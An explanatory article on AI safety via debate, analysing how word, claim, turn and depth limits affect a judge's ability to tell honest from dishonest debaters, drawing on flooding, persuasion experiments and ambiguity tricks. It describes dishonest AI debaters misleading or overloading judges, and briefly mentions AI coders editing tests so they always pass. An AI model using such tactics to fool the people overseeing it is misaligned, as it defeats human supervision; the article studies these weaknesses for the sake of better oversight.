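# Word and claim limits in AI debate, and honest arguments that need more room

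## How a debate is judged, and what can be limited

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. The designers have to decide how much each side may write. A short debate takes little effort to judge and leaves little room for tricks, but some correct answers need a long explanation.

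Consider a debate over whether life on Earth evolved over billions of years. The dishonest debater, who defends the wrong answer, opens with a dozen one-line claims, such as that radiometric dating doesn't work and that there are no transitional fossils. To answer the first, the honest debater has to explain what radioactive decay is, why its rate is steady and how a laboratory works out a rock's age, which takes at least a paragraph. If both sides have the same word limit, the honest debater can answer only two or three claims, leaving the judge with nine or ten unanswered. Removing the limit lets the honest debater answer all twelve, but the judge then has pages to read and the dishonest debater can add another twelve.

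### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's mistake pass. The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as the paper's example, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

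The proposal depends on the claim that, in debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it holds, a system trained to win should end up honest, because a skilled opponent can expose its false statements. If it doesn't, training to win could just as easily reward lying. This might happen, for example, if the number of lines is limited and a lie takes one line but its refutation takes ten.

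Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which favours Alaska. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which makes Bali the better choice again. The debaters follow one path through a large tree of possible arguments, without discussing beaches or the average summer temperature in Alaska. Irving and colleagues think debates can be short because long arguments usually get their length from covering many branches, while two strong opponents will steer towards the branch that decides the question.

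Under the 2018 rule, a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, however many points the opponent has made. This makes it risky to flood a debate with false claims, because each one gives the honest debater another flaw to expose, and the honest debater can refute one and leave the rest unanswered. Competitive debating, by contrast, penalises a debater who leaves points unanswered.

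But the judge has to apply that rule, and Irving and colleagues concede that people may find it unintuitive. A judge may still believe an emotionally convincing point after seeing that another point from the same debater was misleading. The rule also doesn't suit a case built on many pieces of weak evidence, where one bad piece needn't invalidate the rest. For such cases they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They call for experiments before anyone relies on this.

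The labels "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" don't always fit the game as proposed. Both sides choose what to argue for and may give the same answer, so nobody has to lie. But experimenters often assign one side the wrong answer because they want to know whether the honest debater wins.

### Why the judge's time is the scarce resource

The proposal concerns training. Once training is over, the system can simply answer the question: Irving and colleagues note that the game may then stop as soon as the answers are in, with no debate at all. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) draws the same line, treating debate as a way of producing training rewards from a fixed, weaker judge and setting it apart from methods that have finished models argue in order to get a better answer on the spot. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts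 supply the reward.)

Debates need a judge because some tasks can't be checked reliably by direct inspection. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of AI systems that write software and, when the training set-up has a small flaw, edit the tests so that they always pass. A human expert would struggle to inspect every line such a system produces. Debate is supposed to reduce the inspection to something a person can manage.

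That still leaves many debates to judge, because training requires repeated verdicts. Irving and colleagues propose training another model to predict human judges' decisions and having it judge most of the debates. This reduces the human work, but people still have to read some debates so that the predictor can learn from their decisions.

A judge can run short of working memory as well as time. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of a hundred statements in which the judge can hold only three in mind at once. Every step might be correct, and the judge might still lose track of the argument. Training gives the debaters a reason to find such weaknesses, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

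*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which human debaters stood in for AI systems. The goal was for a judge to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. AI debaters could easily produce many times more text than a judge can read in ten minutes. What matters is therefore how much the judge has to read, which can be much less than the debaters write.

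### Flooding and the Gish gallop

Flooding means making more weak claims than the opponent has room to refute. It is popularly called the Gish gallop, a term from US disputes over teaching evolution. Eugenie Scott, the founding director of the National Center for Science Education, coined it in 1994 after the creationist Duane Gish, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s ‘Gish Gallop’ Debate Tactic Comes from Creationists* (2024). Gish often challenged biologists to public debates, where they had a few minutes to sort out what he had said.

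Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, used the phrase "Gish Gallop" as much for a format as for a tactic, since the creationist at such an event may run on for 45 minutes or an hour. In her example, the creationist needs only one sentence to say that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary biologist, has said that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The opponent then has to explain that Gould was talking about how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and that a scientist's fame doesn't settle a question anyway. Even if the opponent deals with several such claims, the audience is left thinking "yeah, but" about the ones that went unanswered.

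Scott's later definition, which NCSE (her former organisation) quotes from a 2023 newspaper column, adds that the information may be "accurate or not". This makes it harder to detect flooding by counting claims. If an honest debater gives twelve good reasons and a dishonest one gives twelve bad ones, the count is the same, and the judge can tell them apart only by examining the reasons.

Her remedy was to narrow the subject and shorten the turns. One side speaks for ten minutes on a single topic, the other rebuts for five, the first gets two more minutes, and then they swap. Yet in the same article she complains that evolution is a complex set of ideas that is hard to explain quickly to an audience with little science. Scott advises scientists who do debate to attack the creationist's case and not bother explaining evolution. That may be a sound tactic on stage, but it is a real loss for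 a method meant to reward the best explanation of the right answer.

### Five kinds of limit

"Keep it short" can mean several things, and they don't have the same effects.

A word limit caps the length of one turn or of one side's whole case, counted in words, characters or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It saves the judge reading time, but it may hurt a debater who has to explain an unfamiliar concept before using it. *Writeup* sets a strict limit of 250 characters, or about forty English words, for an argument including the claim it supports. Objections get another 250.

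A limit on the number of turns keeps a debate from going on forever, but it may hurt whichever side still has a good reply when the turns run out. In the vacation example, a three-turn limit would have given Alice the win on a passport problem that Bob could solve in his next sentence. The number of turns also affects which problems debate can solve in theory. Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that can do only a modest amount of computation. With a fixed number of turns, perfect debaters can lead this judge to the right answer on a restricted class of problems. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, they can do so for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

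A claim limit sets a maximum number of separate assertions in a turn or a debate. It saves the opponent from having to answer everything at once, but it may hurt a side whose case really has many parts. The OpenAI rules allow two to four supporting claims per argument, on top of the character limit. A word limit alone favours a debater who asserts without explaining, since a dozen bare assertions fit in the space of two explanations. If only claims are limited, a debater can string five assertions together and call them one.

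A depth limit caps the number of rounds in which a claim may be expanded, meaning it becomes the whole subject of the next round. The limit saves rounds, but it may hurt a debater whose opponent's error lies deeper than the limit. Suppose the debaters disagree about how many prime numbers there are below roughly a million. They can split the range in half, find a half they disagree about, and split again. After twenty splits they reach a single number, which the judge can test. If the limit is ten, the judge is left with two rival counts for a range of about a thousand numbers.

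Finally, a designer can limit the number of checks the judge makes, whatever the length of the transcript. This directly reduces the judge's work, but it may hurt an honest debater who cannot find the one place worth checking. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must look at, in the question and transcript together, to be sure of deciding correctly, regardless of how much the debaters write.

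Their simplest construction shows how far the two quantities can come apart. Picture a long calculation as a circuit of *s* gates, each of which takes two inputs and gives one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts the lot or points to one gate whose stated output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then three more: the output of that gate and its two inputs. So

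checks needed ≤ log₂ *s* + 3.

For a circuit of about a million gates, Alice writes a million values and the judge reads 23 bits. The result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty gate if there is one. It also assumes the judge never misreads a step, which is a demanding assumption for a person reading an argument in English.

### When an argument is complete

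A complete argument has every step the judge needs to accept the conclusion. Whether an argument is complete, and how long it must be to be complete, therefore depends on the judge.

One question in the OpenAI experiments is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. A physicist needs about three lines of proof. A floating body displaces its own weight of water. Melting doesn't change the weight of the ice, and the trapped air weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills the space that the ice took up below the surface, and the level stays the same. For a layperson, this proof is incomplete because it doesn't explain why weight matters here and volume doesn't, whether the bubble makes the cube float higher, or where the air goes. The same proof with those explanations might take thirty lines.

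In *Debate update*, a follow-up to the OpenAI work, Barnes and Christiano think the gap is often much wider than this. An expert has concepts that allow a compact argument, and may trust them more from long experience than from any proof. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could write out, in reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check at every step.

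Under the OpenAI rules, the judge takes as true any claim on which both debaters agree, so the honest debater has to spell out only what the opponent disputes. Irving and colleagues give a fairly extreme example from abstract mathematics, in which the debaters agree on three premises and the judge only has to see that a fourth statement follows from them, without knowing what the terms mean. They expect the example to make readers uneasy. Some unease is justified, because a dishonest opponent doesn't have to concede anything, and an honest debater who plans on concessions may run out of room.

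Designers can respond in four broad ways. They can set tight limits, as Scott recommends for the stage, and accept that some honest cases won't fit. They can give debaters more room, which takes more of the judge's time and makes flooding easier. They can keep every text short and expand one disputed claim at a time, as the OpenAI rules do. Or they can let each side write its whole case first and then restrict the replies, so that the judge reads closely only where the debaters disagree.

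## The case for tight limits

Tight limits make sense if judges have little attention to give and honest debaters can win without much of it.

Researchers who run debate experiments already plan for judges who skim. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 400 people each do a practice round and then judge one six-turn AI debate about a detective story. They paid a bonus for the right verdict and made judges spend a minimum time on each turn. They then excluded 31 people who read faster than 400 words a minute or failed a check on the story. A judge with fifty debates to read will presumably read less carefully, especially if the debates are long.

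It is harder to show that an honest debater can manage with so little room.

### Why one line of argument may be enough

Irving and colleagues think a judge can decide a debate by reading only one line of argument, and they explain why with the board game Go. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves, but can watch two professionals play one game and conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player. The amateur doesn't need to see the other games they might have played, because a player with a better move available would have played it. Similarly, a judge who reads one line of argument between two strong debaters can infer that the loser had no better reply, because the loser would have used it.

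Tight limits only work if debaters have to stand by their answers. In the vacation debate, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Suppose Alice then switches to Hawaii, which is warm and needs no passport. Irving and colleagues think she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bali was a good enough reply to her original claim. If debaters could switch whenever an answer failed, every switch would start a new debate and no limit would be long enough.

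The answer under dispute can still be long. Irving and colleagues give the example of a 100-page summary of how well quantitative easing works (central banks buying bonds to stimulate the economy). The judge doesn't have to read all of it, because the debaters can show small parts, such as a passage that one of them thinks is wrong.

Some questions can't be settled within a tight limit, however well the debaters choose their passages. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who says so and successfully defends that claim. In a debate of 100 moves about who wins a very long board game, Alice might say that 100 moves won't decide it. She and her opponent, Bob, then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If she is still holding out after 100 moves, she was right. A debate under a tight limit would then end in an admission of ignorance where it might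 otherwise have ended in a wrong answer. But if judges accept such pleas too easily, debaters will plead ignorance about everything. Irving and colleagues concede that designers could only partly measure whether they had the balance right.

### The pixel game

The 2018 paper includes one experiment, which has a very tight limit. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see an image that the judge can't see. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has seen four or six. They can't lie about a pixel, but they can choose to reveal any pixel in the pen stroke.

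The judge is an image classifier that Irving and colleagues trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The debaters are not trained. They search 10,000 possible continuations for every move, with full access to the judge, so they play close to the best possible game against it.

The table shows how often the judge picked the right digit from random pixels, and how often the honest debater won.

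| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar must name a false digit before the first pixel is revealed, and the judge then compares only that digit with the true one. In the column before it, the liar wins if the judge believes any wrong digit. This commitment accounts for over two-thirds of the improvement over random pixels when four pixels are shown, and about half when six are shown.

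Making the liar name a digit first helps because the honest debater can reveal only two or three pixels. If the liar has said "8", the honest debater can use them all to show where the true digit differs from an 8. Otherwise, those few pixels have to rule out all nine other digits.

Having the judge choose between two digits instead of ten did not simply make the task easier, because Irving and colleagues ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked. The honest debater therefore still has to beat every wrong digit, but can choose different pixels against each.

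Making the liar commit to a digit in advance also makes the outcome depend less on the debate's length. Cutting the debate from six pixels to four lowers the honest debater's win rate by 14.7 percentage points when the liar can change digit, but by only 3.7 when the liar can't. Even with commitment, the honest debater's losses rise by a third, from 11.1% of images to 14.8%. A designer who wants short debates should therefore make both sides state exactly what they are defending before the debate starts.

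In most of the remaining lies, the dishonest debater passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9, for instance a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues blame the rule that debaters can show only inked pixels. The easiest way to prove that a digit isn't an 8 is to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. The honest debater couldn't do that, so for these images the kind of evidence allowed mattered as well as the amount.

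Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which the image shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can talk freely, but each may reveal only one pixel per game. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob says it's a blade of grass, and that a dog is playing in the grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a particular pixel and Bob can't explain it away. Alice can describe colours for most of the game without revealing her pixel, because Bob can reveal his to expose a lie, and he concedes the point if he doesn't. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge in this game when the players knew how to play, but they tried it only informally.

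Neither game tests flooding. In the digit game, a misleading move and the reply to it each use one pixel, whereas a creationist can make a claim in one line that takes a biologist a paragraph to refute.

### What a limit does to flooding

Suppose a bare claim takes *a* words, a refutation takes *r* words, and each side has *W* words. A dishonest debater who does nothing but assert can make *W*/*a* claims, and an honest debater who does nothing but refute can answer *W*/*r* of them. The share left unanswered is

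1 − (*W*/*r*) ÷ (*W*/*a*) = 1 − *a*/*r*.

When both debaters have the same word limit, tightening it reduces the number of unanswered claims but not their share. Suppose a claim takes 15 words and a refutation takes 60. With 180 words each, the dishonest debater can make twelve claims and the honest debater can refute three, leaving nine unanswered. With 600 words each, the dishonest debater can make forty claims and the honest debater can refute ten, leaving thirty unanswered. In both cases, 75% of the claims go unanswered.

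If judges strictly follow the rule that one exposed flaw is enough, neither figure matters, because a 60-word reply is sufficient. But judges may find that rule hard to follow just after reading nine unanswered claims.

If each side can make at most *k* claims, the opponent can answer all of them as long as the word limit *W* is at least *k* × *r*, where *r* is the number of words needed to answer one claim. At 60 words per answer, replying to three claims takes 180 words.

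The honest debater also has a case to make, though. If an honest explanation takes *L* words and contains *s* separate claims, the rules have to allow that many claims and leave room to answer the other side's:

*k* ≥ *s* and *W* ≥ *L* + *k* × *r*.

Suppose the explanation takes 300 words, which is again an assumed number. Each side then needs 480 words with a limit of three claims and 1,020 with a limit of twelve. Allowing more claims makes room for an honest case with many parts, but each extra claim adds 60 words to what each side needs for its replies.

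The judge therefore reads a transcript of up to 960 words or up to 2,040. The longer one takes about five minutes at 400 words a minute, the speed above which Liu and colleagues did not believe that people were really reading. At 200 words a minute it takes just over ten minutes, which is more than the OpenAI researchers wanted a judge to spend on a whole debate.

The sums are rough. They leave out replies to replies, which add to the honest debater's work, and they assume that every claim needs its own refutation, which is often too pessimistic. If four of twelve claims about evolution depend on the idea that radioactive decay rates vary, one refutation answers all four, and the honest debater needs nine refutations instead of twelve.

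### Whether extra arguments sway the judge

If people ignored weak arguments, flooding a debate with them would be harmless and there would be less reason for tight limits. The psychologists Petty and Cacioppo published the classic experiment on this in 1984. Participants read a message in favour of a new graduation exam. Some read that the exam would start next year, which gave them a reason to care, and others that it would start in ten years. The message contained either three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak.

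According to a Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality and the number of arguments"), participants with little at stake responded to the number of arguments and not their quality. Those with more at stake responded to quality, so extra strong arguments made the message more persuasive and extra weak ones made it less so. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest an explanation for the first group's response. People who have found that strong cases tend to be longer may learn to treat length as a sign of strength.

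On this evidence, flooding works on inattentive judges and can backfire on attentive ones. Someone paid to judge a stream of debates about other people's questions may well be closer to the inattentive group. But the attentive group wasn't necessarily better at finding the truth. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong message as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts when readers consider it. A well-made false argument could meet that definition.

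Much larger experiments now exist on AI persuasion, although they have no opponent and so don't test debate itself. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK talked to language models that were trying to change their minds on political issues. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than ten when given the other instructions. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

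At 0.30 points per unanswered claim, nine would be worth 2.7 points and thirty would be worth 9, so the number of unanswered claims might matter even when their share stays the same. This is a rough guide at best, because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing a handful of strategies that also differ in other ways, and the correlation behind it is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

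Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. Debate training with generous limits could likewise reduce accuracy by teaching debaters to make more claims and check them less.

A later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), capped length directly. It compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, each trying to persuade a member of the public in a text conversation. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and the AI about 294. Even after the debaters had studied and practised against the AI, it moved opinion 4.1 points more than the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and made it wait as long as a human would before sending, the difference fell to zero, with an interval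 of ±1.7 points.

The capped AI kept roughly 70% of the uncapped AI's persuasive effect with replies less than a fifth as long. This should reassure honest debaters who have to be brief, but dishonest debaters would keep as much of their effect. The researchers changed speed and length together, so the result doesn't show what a word limit would do alone. The topics were also policy opinions with no correct answer, so the study doesn't show whether a cap that makes an AI less persuasive also helps people find the truth.

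The coaching led the human debaters to make 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. This slightly complicates the view that more claims always persuade, but the debaters added only about 1.6 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the expected gain is about half a point, too little for the experiment to detect.

Only the study by Liu and colleagues tests human judges in a debate where the other side can reply. They wrote debates in which one side accuses the real culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect, then changed one side's turns in one of four ways. One change, "verbosity", gives that side another supporting reason, with its own facts and explanation. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, for example, one reason to suspect a guest called Fiona is that her pointed heels would leave marks in the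 bedroom carpet. An additional reason is that she had a purse to hide the necklace in and went to a restroom from which the necklace was visible.

Verbosity moved verdicts 11.1 points towards the more verbose side, the largest estimate among the four changes tested. The interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so the result isn't statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. The other three changes, which included jargon and logical fallacies, had similar estimates. Only the four taken together had a clear effect, of 8.6 points.

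The design resembles flooding in that the opponent never got to answer the extra reason, which the researchers added without changing the opponent's turns. But they kept only changes that shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none in the other direction, so a typical extra reason probably has less effect.

Whether these judges made a mistake is also debatable. The extra reason was relevant and came from the story, and Fiona did take the necklace. Judges should give some weight to a second piece of evidence. But the side accusing the innocent colonel can also have a second reason, that his baggy suit had large pockets. Limiting both sides to the same number of reasons would remove the advantage in both cases, including when a side had more reasons because it was right.

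Liu and colleagues instead suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before reaching a verdict. Judges who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but that may be because careful judges are more likely to mention it.

Model judges may need different rules from human ones. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models favoured longer answers even when the extra text didn't improve them. In Suttle and Lillis (2026), *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, two AI advocates each wrote one submission of at most 300 words about a real appeal case on which the human judges had disagreed. Neither could reply to the other, so this wasn't a full debate, but the shared cap lets researchers examine the number of arguments separately from overall length.

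The side with more arguments did better with some model judges than with others. It won up to 59% of the time with the small model Qwen3-8B as judge, but only 43% with Gemini 3 Pro. In twelve of the twenty judge configurations, the two sides' win rates did not differ significantly. Some of this variation may reflect who wrote the arguments, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more of them than the other advocates, and a judge might favour or dislike its writing for other reasons. Still, a designer can't assume that flooding works on every model judge, or that a limit chosen for one will suit another.

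A short debate also has to give one side the last word. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, tended to pick whichever side spoke last. The human judges in the detective debates seemed to lean the other way. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each speaking order was used for two different stories, so the stories may explain part of the gap. Running each debate in both orders would address the effect of speaking order better than changing the debate's length.

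### Whether anyone can count claims

Debaters will try to get around any limit. Under a word limit, they can write more densely, much as competitive debaters speak faster when time is short. If a dishonest debater cuts each claim from 15 words to 10 and each refutation still takes 60, the share of claims left unanswered rises from 75% to 83%.

A debater can get around a claim limit by packing several claims into one. For example, "Radiometric dating fails because decay rates vary, samples get contaminated and laboratories throw out dates they don't like" is a single sentence with a single conclusion, but a full reply has to refute three claims. If each refutation takes 60 words, that reply takes 180. A limit of three claims was supposed to keep the entire reply to 180 words, but three sentences like this one would need 540.

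Defining a claim does not guarantee that people will count claims the same way. Suttle and Lillis defined an argument as "a freestanding point which directly supports the overall position being advocated" and had two research assistants count the arguments in fifty texts. The assistants agreed on the number in only one text. One consistently drew the boundaries more broadly than the other, though neither was careless.

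Counting went better in the 2025 persuasion study, where GPT-4o's counts of checkable claims correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.87. Statements of fact are probably easier to separate than arguments. But counts can correlate highly without matching. If one counter always finds half as many claims as another, say four instead of eight, their counts correlate perfectly. A researcher can still use such counts to test whether texts with more claims persuade more people, but a referee can't use them to decide whether a debater has broken a limit of five.

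Capping the length of each claim doesn't help much either. Three 60-word claims have room for twelve bare assertions of 15 words each, as many as fit in 180 words with no claim limit. A claim limit adds nothing to a word limit unless something discourages debaters from combining several assertions into one claim.

A designer could avoid the problem of deciding how many claims a sentence contains by having debaters number their claims and treating a numbered claim as defeated if any part of it is refuted. The sentence about radiometric dating would then be a poor choice, because the opponent could defeat all of it by refuting its weakest part in 60 words. This is the one-flaw rule on a smaller scale, and it also depends on the judge applying it.

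The rule would also be hard on honest debaters. One careless aside could invalidate an otherwise sound claim, so a cautious debater would number each step of an explanation as a separate claim. A twelve-step explanation would then need a limit of at least twelve claims, or 1,020 words for each side under the earlier assumptions.

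## What honest debaters lose under tight limits

The calculations in favour of tight limits assumed that an honest explanation takes 300 words, but some take far more. A dishonest debater can often use fewer words, because they can leave a false argument vague while an honest debater has to say exactly what they mean.

### Definitions use up words

In OpenAI's 2019 debates on physics puzzles, phrases that seemed clear but weren't caused a lot of trouble. *Writeup* gives an example in which an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases and the water spills over.

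Some made-up numbers show what is wrong. Suppose the iceberg consists of 900 grams of ice around a 200-millilitre air bubble that is entirely below the waterline. At that weight, the iceberg pushes aside 900 millilitres of water, so 700 millilitres of ice and 200 of air are under water. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 900 millilitres of ice are under water.

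| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before | After | "It increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 700 ml | 900 ml | True | Doesn't follow |
| Ice and air | 900 ml | 900 ml | False | Would follow |

The argument has the form "X is true, and X implies Y". No single meaning of X makes both halves true, but the dishonest debater never has to defend both at once. If the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater means the ice only. If the honest debater disputes that the water spills over, the dishonest debater means the ice and the air. Philosophers call a similar trick the motte-and-bailey fallacy: asserting a bold claim, then retreating to a modest one when challenged.

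The honest debater can point out the switch. *Writeup* suggests replying that the opponent first used the phrase for all the displaced water and is now defending a claim about the ice alone. The suggested wording takes about 220 of the 250 characters allowed, which leaves about 30 to explain why the water level stays the same. In practice, this reply didn't work reliably.

The phrase also has more than two meanings. "Displacement" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water that the weight of the ice pushes aside. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the net downward force, which is slightly smaller because the iceberg also displaces air, which holds it up a little. If the debaters can't narrow the phrase to one meaning in the space the judge will read, the dishonest debater can switch between the meanings that remain.

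A judge can't simply rule against whoever is ambiguous, because the honest debater will write ambiguous sentences too. The OpenAI rules let debaters number a piece of text and refer back to it by number, so they don't have to repeat a definition, but they still have to fit it in once.

More room doesn't automatically solve the problem. The OpenAI researchers began with free-text debates, which didn't work reliably even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In one, the honest debater asked what would happen if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question to change the subject. The researchers then tried expanding one disputed claim at a time, but ambiguity became more of a problem because a claim separated from its argument loses the context that helped fix its meaning.

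A tight limit can also force the honest debater to choose between attacking the opponent's argument and explaining their own. Dishonest debaters in these debates often split the problem up in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true. According to *Writeup*, honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they gave their own explanation. Scott's advice to scientists on stage, to attack the creationist's case and skip the explanation, would have worked badly here.

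The general problem arises whenever a debate depends on something too large for the judge to read. Suppose the dishonest debater makes a false claim about how a very long calculation ends, and describes the computer's memory at the start, the midpoint and the end. If these descriptions were complete, the honest debater could find a half that contains an error and challenge it. But suppose the memory holds 1,000 bits and the judge can read only 900. The 100 missing bits mean that the description of the midpoint fits 2¹⁰⁰ different states, or about 10³⁰. The dishonest debater can wait for the challenge before choosing among them, picking a state that really does follow from the start if the first half is challenged, or one that really does lead to the claimed end if the second half is.

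This is also why ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. A computer with about as much memory as the transcript takes up could find each side's best play by trying every possible debate, so a short debate can't settle a problem that needs more memory than that.

### When the readable argument is longer than the reasoning

An honest debater may know the answer for reasons that the judge can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, distinguishes *t*, the number of steps in the AI's own reasoning, from *T*, the number of steps in an argument that a person could judge one step at a time.

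The simplest debate in the post works like the circuit of gates. One AI writes out all *T* steps, and the judge checks only the one that the other AI disputes. The judge's work stays the same however large *T* becomes, but the honest AI has to produce the whole argument, which may be impossible. In the post's example, an AI has learned efficient rules of thumb from its training data, and the human-readable justification would be about as long as the data itself.

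One of the post's examples is a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, in which the AI must leave out any study with clear methodological flaws. A person can judge whether a given study has such a flaw. An AI that has seen many studies might recognise a bad one at once from a combination of small signs, but need a long explanation to show a layperson why those signs matter.

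There is a theoretical reason to think that a human-readable version of an AI's argument always exists. According to a widely held thesis in computer science, a standard model of a computer can run any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, meaning that the number of steps grows to at most some fixed power of the original number. If human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, the length of the human-readable argument is at most some fixed power of the length of the AI's argument. But that power could be large. The post gives the example of 100, at which ten steps of AI reasoning could become 10¹⁰⁰ steps for a person.

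Barnes and Christiano draw a related distinction between knowing something by reasoning step by step and knowing it by generalising from experience. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge. Experts use both, which is partly why they are justified in believing far more than they could prove to a layperson in reasonable time. An honest debater may therefore have to replace an intuition with an argument that played no part in reaching the answer, so a judge can't treat a mismatch between the argument and the debater's real reasons as a sign of dishonesty.

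Barnes and Christiano also started writing out complete honest arguments, as trees of claims, for some of the physics puzzles, which were short and came from a popular physics book. Two of the trees had around thirty claims each, with less than half of the argument expanded. An argument for a puzzle about three icebergs had more than twenty claims, and only one branch reached a point simple enough for the judge to decide. Under the 2019 rules, an argument may contain at most four supporting claims, so thirty claims would fill at least eight arguments.

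A looser word limit would help with a tree of sixty or a hundred claims, but not with an argument of 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The usual hope for very long arguments is that debaters can use the AI's shorter argument as a guide and expand only the steps they dispute. Suppose the AI's argument has 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 human-readable steps to justify. The full version has a million steps, but debaters who write out the AI's argument and expand one disputed step write only 2,000. This works only if the honest debater can tell which step to dispute, which is sometimes impossible.

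### When each side can show only a few facts

A debater can mislead a judge without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to show. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) work out how many facts each side must be able to show for the truth to win.

In their model, the world is a long list of facts, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question has a true answer that is also between 0 and 1, so a yes-or-no question has the answer 1 or 0. Two debaters know the whole list, and each gives an answer, *a*₁ or *a*₂. They then take turns revealing one fact at a time until each has revealed *N*. Debaters can't lie about the facts, because the judge could check. The judge starts with correct beliefs about how likely each fact is, updates on the 2*N* revealed facts, and ends with an estimate *e* of the answer. The first debater's score is

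|*e* − *a*₂| − |*e* − *a*₁|,

and the second debater's is the same number with the opposite sign. Whoever is closer to the judge's estimate wins.

If the true answer depends on at most *N* facts, the truth wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on *N* + 1 facts, the truth is no longer guaranteed to win. For some such questions, both debaters do best by giving an answer that is as wrong as possible. For others, the average error is ½.

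With *N* turns per side and one fact per turn, the judge sees 2*N* facts, but the honest debater can guarantee that only *N* of them are relevant, because the opponent can spend every turn on irrelevant ones. A question that depends on twelve facts therefore needs twelve turns per side, and the judge has to take in 24 facts.

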